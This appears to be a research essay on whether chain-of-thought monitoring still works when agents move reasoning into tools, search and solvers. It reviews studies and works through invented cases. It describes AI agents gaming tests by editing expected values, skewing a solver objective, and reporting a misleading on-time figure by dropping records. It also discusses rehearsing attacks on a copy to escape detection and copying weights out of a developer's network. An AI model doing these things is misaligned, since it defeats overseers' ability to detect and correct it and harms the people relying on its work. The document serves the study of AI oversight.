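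With its thinking mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64.7% of Terminal-Bench-2, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic had published a figure of 59.1%. The result gives a rough idea of how far an agent can get by trying things out, but it doesn't measure what the model can do without chain-of-thought, because the model could still write ordinary text between tool calls.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how directly models reached a solution. After each edit, they calculated what share of the changed lines in the nearest known correct fix was still missing from the code. An edit that increased this share counted as backtracking. The backtracking figures cover only successful runs. SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro both consist of real software bugs and requests, and those in Pro need larger changes.

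| Model | Edits that backtracked, Verified | Tasks solved, Verified | Edits that backtracked, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4% | 80.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 80.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 80.2% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 9.6% | 77.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 5.6% | 72.4% | 2.7% |

So repeated guessing in the code itself, as in the van example, was uncommon. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro made the whole fix in a single edit in 77% of its successful runs on Verified. These models did much of their experimenting outside the code they were fixing. Opus 4.6 ran throwaway scripts from early on and the project's own tests towards the end, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used throwaway scripts almost throughout.

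Two of the runs show why backtracking is hard to interpret. On one task, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a correct fix with its first edit, then replaced it with a more complicated check and never restored it. On another, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote a correct fix first, then restored the original file to see how the unfixed code behaved. This exposed a second bug, and the model fixed both. In each log, one edit turns correct code into incorrect code. As in run 4 of the van example, a monitor that can't see the reasoning has to wait for the next few steps to find out whether the edit was a mistake or an experiment.

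### When failure is expensive

Gupta and colleagues ran their agents in isolated containers, where an agent could undo an edit or restore a file with one command. Trial and error works well there because each attempt takes little effort, gives fast feedback and can be reversed.

Slow feedback already causes some tasks to fail. Terminal-Bench-2 normally limits time and memory, and removing these limits raised success rates by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that had repeatedly run out of time, some of which involve training a model.

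Delaying feedback can also restore written reasoning. An agent that sends several commands in one batch needs more forethought, because it has to choose the second command before seeing the result of the first. Gupta and colleagues found that batching led Claude models to shift effort into written reasoning. It did not make Gemini or Grok reason more, but it did improve their results.

Trial and error can work much less well when failures might be noticed. Suppose each attempt at a task has an independent 30% chance of working. An agent with six attempts and no risk of being stopped succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. If each failure instead has a 50% chance of alerting someone who stops the agent, its chance of success falls to about 46%. To get back to 88%, the agent would have to prepare well enough to raise each attempt's chance of working from 30% to about 79%.

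Some severe harms are hard to achieve by trial and error. A model that tries to copy its weights out of its developer's network may get one chance before someone revokes its access. Other harms depend on physical experiments, which are slow and expensive to learn from.

An agent can cause other harms through trial and error. An agent that attacks thousands of poorly defended computers can fail on most of them and move on. A coding agent trying to hide a flaw can rerun the developer's tests until the flaw goes undetected, and each failure looks like an ordinary failed test.

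An agent that gets only one attempt on the real system may still be able to use trial and error by building a copy and practising there, where it can fail without consequences. If the copy is accurate, the real attempt could then be a short script that the agent already knows will work. The agent would still have to think about what might go wrong because of defences it can't see, such as an alarm it doesn't know about.

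The experiments described here used mathematics problems, simulated environments, websites and code in containers, so they offer little evidence about how much reasoning an agent would write out before a step it could not undo. Rehearsing such a step does at least require actions that a monitor can see. If a monitor sees an agent building a copy of its developer's login system, it can flag this before the real attempt begins.

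## Web search and retrieval in place of reasoning about hazardous knowledge

An agent can also avoid some reasoning by looking up what other people have worked out. This matters most for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. Developers worry, for example, that a model could help an untrained person do things in chemistry or biology that used to take an expert. A monitor may see the agent deriving such knowledge, but the agent may not need to derive it if it is on a web page.

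Suppose the delivery company starts carrying fruit and flowers and gives its agent a search engine. The agent could look up a fact, such as the right storage temperature for carnations, or a tested procedure, such as how to clean a refrigerated van. It could also combine several sources to reach a conclusion that appears in none of them. For example, it might learn from one page that ripe bananas give off ethylene, from another that ethylene makes carnations wilt, and from the van's manual that the cooling unit recirculates the air. From these it could conclude that bananas and carnations should travel in separate vans.

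| Use of search | What the search supplies | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | The answer | Ask for it and recognise it |
| Looking up a procedure | The steps, in order | Choose a suitable version and adapt it |
| Combining sources | The separate pieces | Decide which pieces matter, settle conflicts and draw the conclusion |

Only combining sources clearly calls for extended reasoning, and even then the need depends on the number of steps. The conclusion about bananas takes two short steps, which a capable model may complete in its activations. Planning mixed loads for sixty products would take far more steps, especially if the storage guides disagree.

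### Recall without written reasoning

The claim that models must reason in text was already weak for factual questions before agents had search engines, because a model that has learned a fact, such as the storage temperature of carnations, can usually state it immediately.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that tested models both with a chain of thought and with an immediate answer. On average, a chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

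They then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain from writing out reasoning came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Writing also gave no overall gain on MuSiQue, whose questions each require combining several facts, so simple combinations of sources may not need much text either. When writing helped, it was mostly by letting the model carry out calculations, which a symbolic solver did better.

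Sprague and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, which wrote a chain of thought because they were prompted to. Results for models trained to reason are less clear. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, and asked each model 2,000 factual questions, most of which needed only a single fact. All three did better with reasoning on. With reasoning, the models also gave some correct answers that they almost never gave without it, even over 100 attempts.

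To find out why, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the extra length must have contributed. This is bad for monitoring because the model gained from having more tokens in which to compute, even though they contained no reasoning for a monitor to read.

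Filler never helped as much as real reasoning. Most of the remaining benefit came from related facts that the model recalled before answering. When Gekhman and colleagues gave the model a short list of these facts and switched reasoning off, it kept most of the gain, even though they had removed any statement that revealed the answer. A model asked about carnations might first list what it knows about other cut flowers, which would at least show a monitor the topic.

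Training can reduce the need for written reasoning when models recall facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer factual questions without explicit reasoning. Recall improved by an average of about 27% relative to the starting level, across three model families and three sets of questions. The test questions shared no facts with the training data, so the models must have become better at reaching knowledge they already had. Gekhman and colleagues also found that stronger models gained less from reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that asking GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step added only 1.1 to 1.3 points on factual questions, but this is weak evidence about whether reasoning is needed, because GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model and could already reason without being asked.

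Written reasoning therefore helps models recall obscure facts, but models don't need it for most common ones. A search engine removes much of the remaining need, because an agent can look up facts it can't recall.

### Derivations that someone has already done

Search can also replace a calculation. Suppose the cooling unit fails in a van at 2 °C on a day when it is 25 °C outside, and the company wants to know how long the load will stay below 8 °C. The van gains 20 watts of heat for each degree of difference between outside and inside, and the load takes 950,000 joules to warm by one degree. An agent could work out the answer from the standard law of heating and cooling, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

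950,000 ÷ 20 = 47,500 seconds, or about 13.2 hours  
13.2 × ln((25 − 2) ÷ (25 − 8)) = 13.2 × 0.302, or about 4 hours

To work out how long a van takes to warm up, an agent has to choose the right physical law, find two properties of the van and its load, and do the calculation. But if the manufacturer has published a table of warming times, the agent can search for the van's model number and read off "4 hours".

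The hard part of the task still involved several steps that depended on one another, but an engineer did them years before the agent started. An interpreter, by contrast, does the work during the task and leaves a program that a monitor can rerun. A monitor can check that the agent copied the right entry from the manufacturer's table, but the table doesn't show how the engineer got the number.

Looking up a procedure can save even more work. A tested recipe reflects what its author learned from failed attempts, so an agent that finds one can skip both the planning and the trial and error. The results in Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues' *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for agents with software tools, fit this account. Agents did best where published methods existed and worst where they had to devise their own, although every model beat the median human expert on every task. However,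 the study did not compare agents with and without search, and a model may have learned a published method in training rather than looked it up.

If the crucial part of a method is unpublished, the agent has to derive it. Some developers of biological AI tools withhold part of their methods or data for this reason, while others do so to protect commercial value. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether agents can fill the gaps from limited public information. If they can, withholding these details offers less protection. Withholding them may still help a monitor, because an agent has more to work out when it reconstructs a method than when it downloads one.

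### Models trained without hazardous material

A developer can also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full dataset and others after removing documents that might teach knowledge relevant to biological threats.

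Their filter began with a list of key terms. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small language model trained to recognise hazardous content, and removed 4.96% of that stage's documents. This second check took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

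The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On questions about the removed topics, they did no better than guessing when the researchers scored each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can compare the options for clues. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 more training steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards.

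Supplying the information in the prompt was much more effective. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert working from memory but trivial for anyone with the abstract. When the researchers included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one, which shows that the filtered models could still use the knowledge they lacked when it was in the prompt.

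This test covers only the simplest use of search. It gave the models the right abstract, which contained the answer, so they didn't have to choose a query, compare sources or carry out a procedure. A model that knows little about a field might do all of these badly, for example because it doesn't know the technical term to search for. The models were also small by current standards, and filtering may affect larger ones differently. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models.

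O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. But every defence failed when the researchers both retrained the model on hazardous text and supplied the abstract.

Filtering can help a monitor see when a model seeks hazardous knowledge. A model can recall a fact from its weights without leaving any trace, but a filtered model has to get the fact from elsewhere, and if it uses a search tool, the request appears in the log. An overseer who controls the tool can record the request or block it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting its own model could let trusted users' agents consult a restricted database and deny access to everyone else. These controls don't work if the user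 runs the model privately and chooses which tools to connect.

### How much search improves performance

In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models on more than 1,900 biology research tasks, with and without web search and code execution. The tools helped substantially when the answer was in the text of a particular paper, patent or clinical trial record. They helped less when it was in a paper's supplementary files, which come in many formats. Even with tools, the models did poorly when they had to navigate a specialised database, or find a paper and then read one of its figures. Laurent and colleagues conclude that better reasoning alone would not fix these problems, because the models often failed to retrieve the information they needed.

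Meta found a similar benefit when assessing the risks of a coding model before release. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it gave four open models questions that typically require one specific scientific paper, with and without a retrieval tool. The tool "dramatically lifts performance", and these were the only questions in that group of biology tests on which any model reached the level of human experts. But Meta had stocked the tool with every paper the questions drew on, which makes retrieval much easier than searching the open web.

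The quality of the search tool matters too. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) presents a system that searches a database of life-science papers for a question in ordinary language and returns short passages with their sources. On difficult factual questions, GPT-5.4 scored about 8 points higher with this system than with web search. On a broader set of practical biology tasks, including questions about laboratory protocols, the system raised average accuracy by at most 4.2 points. Better retrieval thus helped more when the answer was already in a paper than when the agent had to apply what it found.

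The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes the same gap within a single task. The institute asked agents to design plasmids, rings of DNA routinely used in research. With search and other tools, agents could find the sequences they needed in online databases, even when the instructions didn't name them. They then struggled to complete the design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. Laurent and colleagues found models much less reliable at retrieving sequences, so success at retrieval seems to depend heavily on the test and the tools.

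*EMBL AI Librarian* compares two agents in a way that helps to separate retrieval from judgement. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether the scientific literature supported, refuted or left uncertain each of 419 claims about how proteins and other molecules interact. One read the retrieved evidence and gave its verdict in response to a single prompt. The other, ProClaim, extracted and labelled individual facts, checked whether it had enough evidence, and searched again if it didn't. The table shows how often each agent agreed with experts.

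| Agent | Ordinary literature search | EMBL AI Librarian |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 51% | 66% |
| ProClaim | 75% | 80% |

ProClaim's extra stages added 24 percentage points with ordinary search but only 14 with the better retrieval system. Good retrieval can therefore replace some of the work of weighing evidence. But another language model, GLM-5, does some of that work when it writes the retrieval system's queries and selects the relevant sentences, and a monitor that reads only the main agent's reasoning would miss those choices. Even the best combination disagreed with the experts on one claim in five.

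None of these studies compares agents that have search and written reasoning with agents that have search alone, so they don't show whether combining sources requires a chain of thought. The closest evidence is the DeepSearch result from Cheng, Huang and colleagues. After being trained to skip unnecessary reasoning, their agents wrote much less overall but still reasoned in text on nearly every turn.

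### Skill, troubleshooting and judgement

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if hazardous information is easy to find, a person can search for it without a model. An agent that only looks up such information would then add little danger. To add more, it has to find material the person would have missed, or help the person understand and use the information.

Two studies suggest that models do this. In an AISI study, people without a scientific background used frontier models, while a comparison group had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with models would have. Scale AI reports that non-experts with access to several models also consistently outperformed an internet-only group on computer-based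 biology tasks.

Language models did not give novices the expected advantage in a trial in a real laboratory. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet during eight weeks of laboratory work. One possible reason for the result is that written instructions cannot replace practice at the bench. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes practical skill as one of the main barriers for untrained people.

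But lack of skill was probably not the whole explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models they used often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial may understate how much current models can help a novice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on a lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard.

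Troubleshooting also takes more than retrieval, because a page can list common reasons an experiment fails, but someone still has to decide which one applies. On AISI's written troubleshooting questions, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts, who averaged 44% in biology. However, written questions may be easier than real troubleshooting because they describe the problem in advance. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests that use figures from published papers can miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work.

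Search results can also conflict. Laurent and colleagues included 150 questions that name a study and ask why a panel of experts judged it unsuitable for answering a particular medical question. The flaw might be an unusual design feature that no standard checklist covers. A search engine can return such a study alongside a sound one without indicating which to trust.

Written reasoning is probably most useful to an agent when it adapts a procedure, diagnoses a failure or chooses between sources. It isn't necessarily required for these tasks, and a model that can do more reasoning without writing it down may need to write less even for them. If the agent is advising a person, some of its judgement will appear in the advice, where a monitor can read it without the chain of thought.

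### Queries as evidence

Search also gives a monitor the agent's queries to read. A query usually has to name its topic, because a search engine can find only what the query describes, but reasoning can leave the topic out. An agent could write "I'll check the number first" and then search for `carnation storage temperature`, in which case a monitor would learn more from the query than from the reasoning. If the query is vague, the pages the agent opens may still show what it was looking for.

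Some retrieval systems are easier to inspect than others. *EMBL AI Librarian* contrasts keyword searches with systems that turn the question and the documents into vectors and return the closest matches. A person can read a keyword query and see which terms and fields it used, but can't tell from the vectors why a passage matched. The EMBL system therefore searches by keyword and attaches to each passage the query that found it. An overseer who can choose an agent's search tool has a reason to prefer this kind of design.

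A search query is much better evidence of what an agent is looking for than of why the user wants it. Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent how to open a particular van's lock without the key, and 999 of them have locked themselves out while one is a thief. If the agent searches with the same query each time, a monitor that flags the query will flag the thief along with 999 innocent people. The monitor can tell from the query that the agent is looking for a way to open the lock, but the chance that any one user is a thief is still 1 in 1,000.

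Students, doctors and safety researchers have good reasons to search for hazardous material that a malicious user might also want. To tell them apart, a monitor needs other evidence, such as a verified account, an earlier message or a later query. If someone asks about a depot's lock and also asks when its security guard goes home, the two queries together are more suspicious than either one alone. A careful user could avoid this by sending the queries from different accounts, so that no single log contains both.

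A search log without suspicious queries is reassuring only if the agent would have needed to search. A model that learned a hazardous fact in training can use it without sending a query. If the developer has filtered that fact out of the training data, and tests confirm that the model can't recall or derive it, the absence of a query is much better evidence that the agent didn't use it. The monitor would also need to see every other way the fact could reach the agent, including files the user uploads and messages from other agents.

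## Whether planning and intent stay in the text when computation moves out

Calculators, solvers, test runs and search engines can do work that an agent would otherwise do in its written reasoning. The main defence of chain-of-thought monitoring is that tools take over only the part a monitor never needed. A solver compares routes, for example, but the model still decides what the routes should achieve and what to do with the answer.

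The defence separates three things that a long chain of thought usually mixes together. Computation means carrying out steps under a known rule, such as adding up the cost of a route. Planning means choosing the method and the order of the steps. Intent is the aim of the steps. In the delivery task, the solver did the computation, the model planned to run the solver and then check every stop, and the intent was to save the company money. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agents that learn to plan and use tools, similarly distinguishes executing tool calls from planning them, which includes choosing when and in what order to make them and revising the plan after feedback.

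Written out, the defence runs as follows:

1. Tools only do what the model asks, so the model must choose the goal, the method and the order of the steps.
2. The model makes those choices in its written reasoning.
3. Those choices are what a monitor needs to know.
4. Moving computation into tools therefore costs the monitor nothing it needed.

The argument is strongest for long, harmful projects. An interpreter has no aims of its own, so a monitor could never have learned the agent's goal from the intermediate values in a thousand-step calculation. A harmful project also involves many choices that a calculator can't make, such as what to do when a stolen password stops working. Moving computation out of the text might help the monitor, because a revealing sentence is easier to find next to 40 tokens of code than among 40,000 tokens of arithmetic.

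Much of this is right about arithmetic. The weakest part is premise 2, because a model can make a choice without writing it down.

### Four levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues argue that the usual test of necessity is too coarse for monitoring, because a model may need text to reach the answer without needing it to process the monitored property. They distinguish four levels, which they illustrate with a model that diagnoses patients and a monitor that has to detect whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis:

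| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need a chain of thought at all | The diagnosis is easy, and the model has it before it starts writing |
| 1 | The model needs a chain of thought to reach the answer | It has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can then take age into account in one forward pass |
| 2 | The model needs a chain of thought to process the monitored property | Age subtly biases the written reasoning and can't affect the answer separately |
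| 3.m | Processing the property takes at least *m* forward passes in a row, devoted mainly to it | The model has to spend at least *m* tokens in a row working on the patient's age |

A case that meets the condition for one level also meets the conditions for all lower levels. Even at the highest level, the model might write unrelated words while it works on the property. Bürger and colleagues still expect chains of thought to become monitorable when *m* is large enough, unless training has taught the model to hide its reasoning or made the text illegible. They think the complex-hint experiments by Emmons and colleagues very likely reached this level, which would explain why those models showed their work.

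Premise 2 is most secure for aims at Level 3.m, but tools can move an aim to a lower level. If an agent has to write out 300 tokens of calculation to work out how to cheat, a monitor can look for the aim in all of that text. With an interpreter, the agent may need only one forward pass to decide to run the calculation, which would leave the monitor much less text in which to detect the same aim.

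### Influences that necessary reasoning left out

Bürger and colleagues tested whether chains of thought mention important influences at the lower levels. They gave two Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models three hard classification tasks: choosing among ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient, choosing among 48 illnesses from a patient interview, and guessing which of 14 sports an Olympic athlete competed in. They used their 1% limit to decide when a chain of thought was necessary.

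To measure how much one fact mattered, they removed it from the prompt and sampled at least a thousand chains of thought with it and a thousand without. If *q*₁ is the share of correct answers with the fact and *q*₀ the share without it, the fact must have influenced at least this fraction of the correct answers:

*R* = (*q*₁ − *q*₀) / *q*₁

For example, if removing the patient's sex lowers accuracy from 50% to 40%, then *R* is 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 20%. The true figure may be higher, because sex may also have influenced answers that the model would have got right without it. The researchers used only cases where removing a fact lowered accuracy by more than 8 percentage points.

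A second language model then checked whether each chain of thought used the fact in its reasoning. Merely copying out the patient's details at the start didn't count. The researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels matched the model's about 93–95% of the time.

Measured this way, sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct thyroid diagnoses. A medical record entry headed "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%, and the chains of thought almost never gave that as a reason either. Qwen3-8B also mentioned the influence of age and sex too rarely in the task with 48 illnesses.

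These failures could still have been at Level 1, with the model doing its necessary reasoning first and adding the effect of sex at the end. To check, Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought written without the fact and found the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed. They then inserted the fact into the prompt, held the model's internal record of its earlier reasoning fixed, and made the model answer immediately. This produced only about 7% of the full effect of sex and 14% of the full effect of the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the written reasoning, even though the text didn't mention sex as a reason. This puts the failures at Level 2 or higher.

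A defender therefore can't assume that an agent's text is informative just because the agent needed to write it. An agent might have to write three paragraphs to set up a difficult solver call, and a preference for one supplier could influence those paragraphs without appearing in them. But the experiments involved no tools, sequences of actions or misconduct, and the models had at most 31 billion parameters. A patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis, and using it takes little work once it is in the prompt. An agent that wants to favour a supplier, however, may have to work out how, which could put its aim at Level 3.m.

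A monitor also can't use the method to find out whether a particular chain of thought left something out. The method compares thousands of answers, so it can show that a fifth of them depended on sex, but not which ones.

### Choosing a tool before writing anything

Premise 2 also assumes that a model decides as it writes. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this for one small planning decision, whether to call a tool. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the model would eventually call a tool from its activations just before the first word of reasoning.

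The probe's score is how often it would rank a random case that ended in a tool call above a random case that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, tested on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL, the scores were above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three.

A tool call can be predictable before the model has decided to make it. If a user asks for the weather and the agent has a weather tool, a person could predict the call from the request alone. The researchers therefore tried to change the decision. They calculated the average difference in activations between cases that ended in a call and cases that didn't, then added or subtracted it while the model worked. The table shows how often this reversed the decision at the strongest setting, with 100 cases in each cell.

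| Model | Requests | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

When the researchers added a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, no decisions changed. The effect therefore came from something specific to tool calls.

The reasoning text often justified the new decision. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool was a volume control. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers pushed it towards a tool call, its reasoning mentioned the same problem but went on to justify a call, and the model set the volume to 100. On When2Call, two other language models agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls that the researchers had induced in Qwen3-4B. In 53 of these, the reasoning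 justified the call mainly by inventing facts, settings or wishes that the user had never expressed. A monitor reading those chains of thought would learn the wrong reason for the call.

But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept applying the push while the model was writing, so the experiment doesn't show that the original decision was final before the first word. The push also failed to change the decision in many cases, especially with GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, but the text may still have changed some decisions.

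In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) found stronger signs that models form decisions during the reasoning. They tried to predict unnecessary calls, which a model makes when none of its tools fits the request. They measured average precision, which reaches 1 when a probe ranks every bad call above every good decision. For Qwen3-4B, it was only 0.083 before the reasoning and 0.676 at the end. Failures to make a needed call were much easier to predict beforehand, with scores of 0.81 to 0.93 across the Qwen3 models. A likely explanation for the difference between the studies is that models settle obvious cases early and doubtful ones while writing.

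Models can decide whether to call a tool without visible reasoning. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and found a single direction in its activations that controls whether it calls a tool. They found it by changing one verb in coding requests, since "write" a function tends to produce a call and "discuss" a function tends to produce prose. In long customer-support conversations with up to 43 tools, removing the same direction stopped 36.7% of the calls, and adding it caused calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Removing or adding a random direction of the same size changed 1.5% and 0% of decisions, respectively.

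A model's written plans can also be a poor guide to what it does. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the activations of six models to predict whether a task needed a tool. These predictions scored 0.89 to 0.96 and were more accurate than the models' own written assessments. When Llama-3.3-70B was told to reason first, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it described the calls it meant to make without producing valid ones.

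These studies show that a model can make a planning choice outside the text and then write a false reason for it. But deciding whether to use a calculator is a much smaller choice than planning how to steal money unnoticed, and none of the studies tested whether a model can settle on an improper goal, or a plan with many steps, before it writes.

### A solver with an improper objective

The studies above don't follow an improper aim into a tool call, but it's possible to work through what would happen. Suppose the planted sentence in the customer file has persuaded the delivery agent to favour a fuel supplier called Northfuel. It asks the solver for this:

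minimise cost − 6 × northfuel_stops

One schedule costs €412 and uses no Northfuel stations, and another costs €420 and uses two. The solver scores the first at 412 and the second at 420 − 12 = 408, so it returns the second as optimal and the company pays €8 too much.

The preference for Northfuel appears in one term of the tool call. A capable model could add that term in a single forward pass, and its chain of thought might contain only "minimise cost and check every stop". Even if the model needed a page of reasoning to get the load limits right, the preference could still be at Level 1.

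This case also shows that solvers remove more than arithmetic from the text. An agent comparing schedules by hand has to apply its goal each time it prefers one to another, and at each comparison it could write something like "€8 more, but two stops at Northfuel". A solver applies the goal thousands of times after the model has written it once.

The extra term doesn't prove that the agent had an improper aim, because the formula is correct if Northfuel pays the company €6 for each stop. The call shows what the solver was asked to optimise, but the reason for the €6 is in a contract, a planted sentence or the model's activations. The agent could also lower Northfuel's prices in the data file by €6 and then ask the solver to minimise cost. The objective would look normal, and the preference for Northfuel would be in the earlier edit.

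### A coding agent that edits a test

A second invented agent has to repair the van-counting function from the six-run example. For 81 crates, the function returns 2 but the test expects 3. After several failed repairs, the agent changes the test's expected value to 2, and all the tests pass.

The edit took a few tokens. The log shows exactly what changed, but not whether the agent wanted to pass dishonestly or believed the company had bought larger vans. The agent might have written down its reason, but it didn't need to in order to make the edit.

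In a similar hypothetical, Bürger and colleagues put a coding task at Level 1 if a model needs text to understand the problem and realise that it can't solve it honestly, but can then decide to cheat without any more reasoning. Tools can make that text unnecessary. If six test runs have failed, the model doesn't have to reason its way to the conclusion that it is stuck. The case then falls to Level 0, and a monitor can't rely on seeing the text that might have given it some warning.

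An agent may also have learned to behave this way without forming a plan each time. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on coding problems with ten tests each. The prompts asked for correct code, but the reward went only to solutions that passed at least one test and failed at least one. After training, the models wrote such solutions for 59–67% of problems, compared with 11–15% for models trained with the correct reward.

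Across this task and two others, the models mostly reasoned about the task in the prompt or wrote little reasoning, and a monitor reading their chains of thought flagged only 18% of the bad outputs on average. In one of the other tasks, models could exceed a word limit threefold after reasoning about how to stay within it. Training had changed the models' behaviour without the new aim appearing in their reasoning. Yan and Hewitt made this aim more visible by describing the reward in the prompt during training. One chain of thought then included "We need to produce buggy solution".

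Yan and Hewitt chose these rewards to cause bad behaviour, and their models had no tools, so their results don't show how often ordinary training produces hidden aims. The results do weaken premise 2, because if training has already made pursuing a goal a habit, the model doesn't have to choose that goal afresh, in text or otherwise.

Tampering with tests also happens in real training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists it among the shortcuts that an automated review found in coding agents' runs. After the developers made their training environment harder to exploit, runs with tampering succeeded about 47% of the time, compared with about 60% for all runs. Such an environment gives agents less reason to learn to tamper, which may protect users better than relying on the agent to reveal it in its chain of thought.

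### An analyst's query that drops records

In the third invented case, a manager asks an agent what share of last month's deliveries arrived on time. There were 1,000 deliveries. Of these, 893 arrived on time, 47 arrived late and 60 never arrived. The agent queries the database with this condition:

`WHERE delivered_at IS NOT NULL`

The condition keeps only deliveries with an arrival time. The agent then divides 893 by 940 and reports that 95% arrived on time. The correct share is 89.3%.

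Writing this condition takes almost no reasoning. Analysts often exclude incomplete records, and a model that has seen many such queries may add the condition from habit. The same line could come from an honest mistake, a wish to please the manager or an attempt to hide the missing parcels. A chain of thought containing only "exclude incomplete rows" would be true in all three cases.

How much the missing intent matters depends on the monitored property. A monitor can check whether the figure is misleading by comparing the condition with the manager's question and counting the excluded records, without knowing why the agent excluded them. To determine whether the agent is deliberately deceiving people, the monitor needs to know the agent's reasons, which can't be established from the query or the result. Premise 3 is therefore too broad, because those reasons are irrelevant to some kinds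 of monitoring.

### Plans that come from somewhere else

Under Premise 1, the model does the planning, but some harmful actions need hardly any, such as changing one dose in a hospital's drug orders. The more access people give an agent, the shorter its harmful plans can be.

A user can also supply the plan. If the user lists eight steps, the agent may write only "following the steps provided" before each call. A monitor with access to the prompt can read the order and method in the user's message. The intent may be entirely the user's, and an agent that doesn't know what the steps are for can't disclose it.

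When an agent finds its plan by searching, someone else has done the planning, perhaps for a harmless purpose. For example, a burglar could use a locksmith's guide to opening a jammed door.

Some solvers, called planners, take a list of possible actions, a starting situation and a goal, and return a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. An agent trying to steal a crate from a depot could describe the doors, guards and cameras, and ask for a sequence that ends with the crate outside and no camera having recorded it. The agent would not have to work out the sequence itself. But it would have to express the goal in terms the planner could use, and the condition "no camera has recorded it" may reveal more about its intent than its chain of thought does.

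The harmful plan may also be unintended. An agent might ask a solver to minimise the number of late deliveries and forget to require that the vans visit every customer. The solver could then leave out stop 11, because a skipped delivery doesn't count as late. A dishonest agent might produce the same schedule by leaving out stop 11 to save fuel. The honest agent had no wish to neglect that customer, so a monitor that searches its text for one will find nothing, even though the customer gets no delivery.

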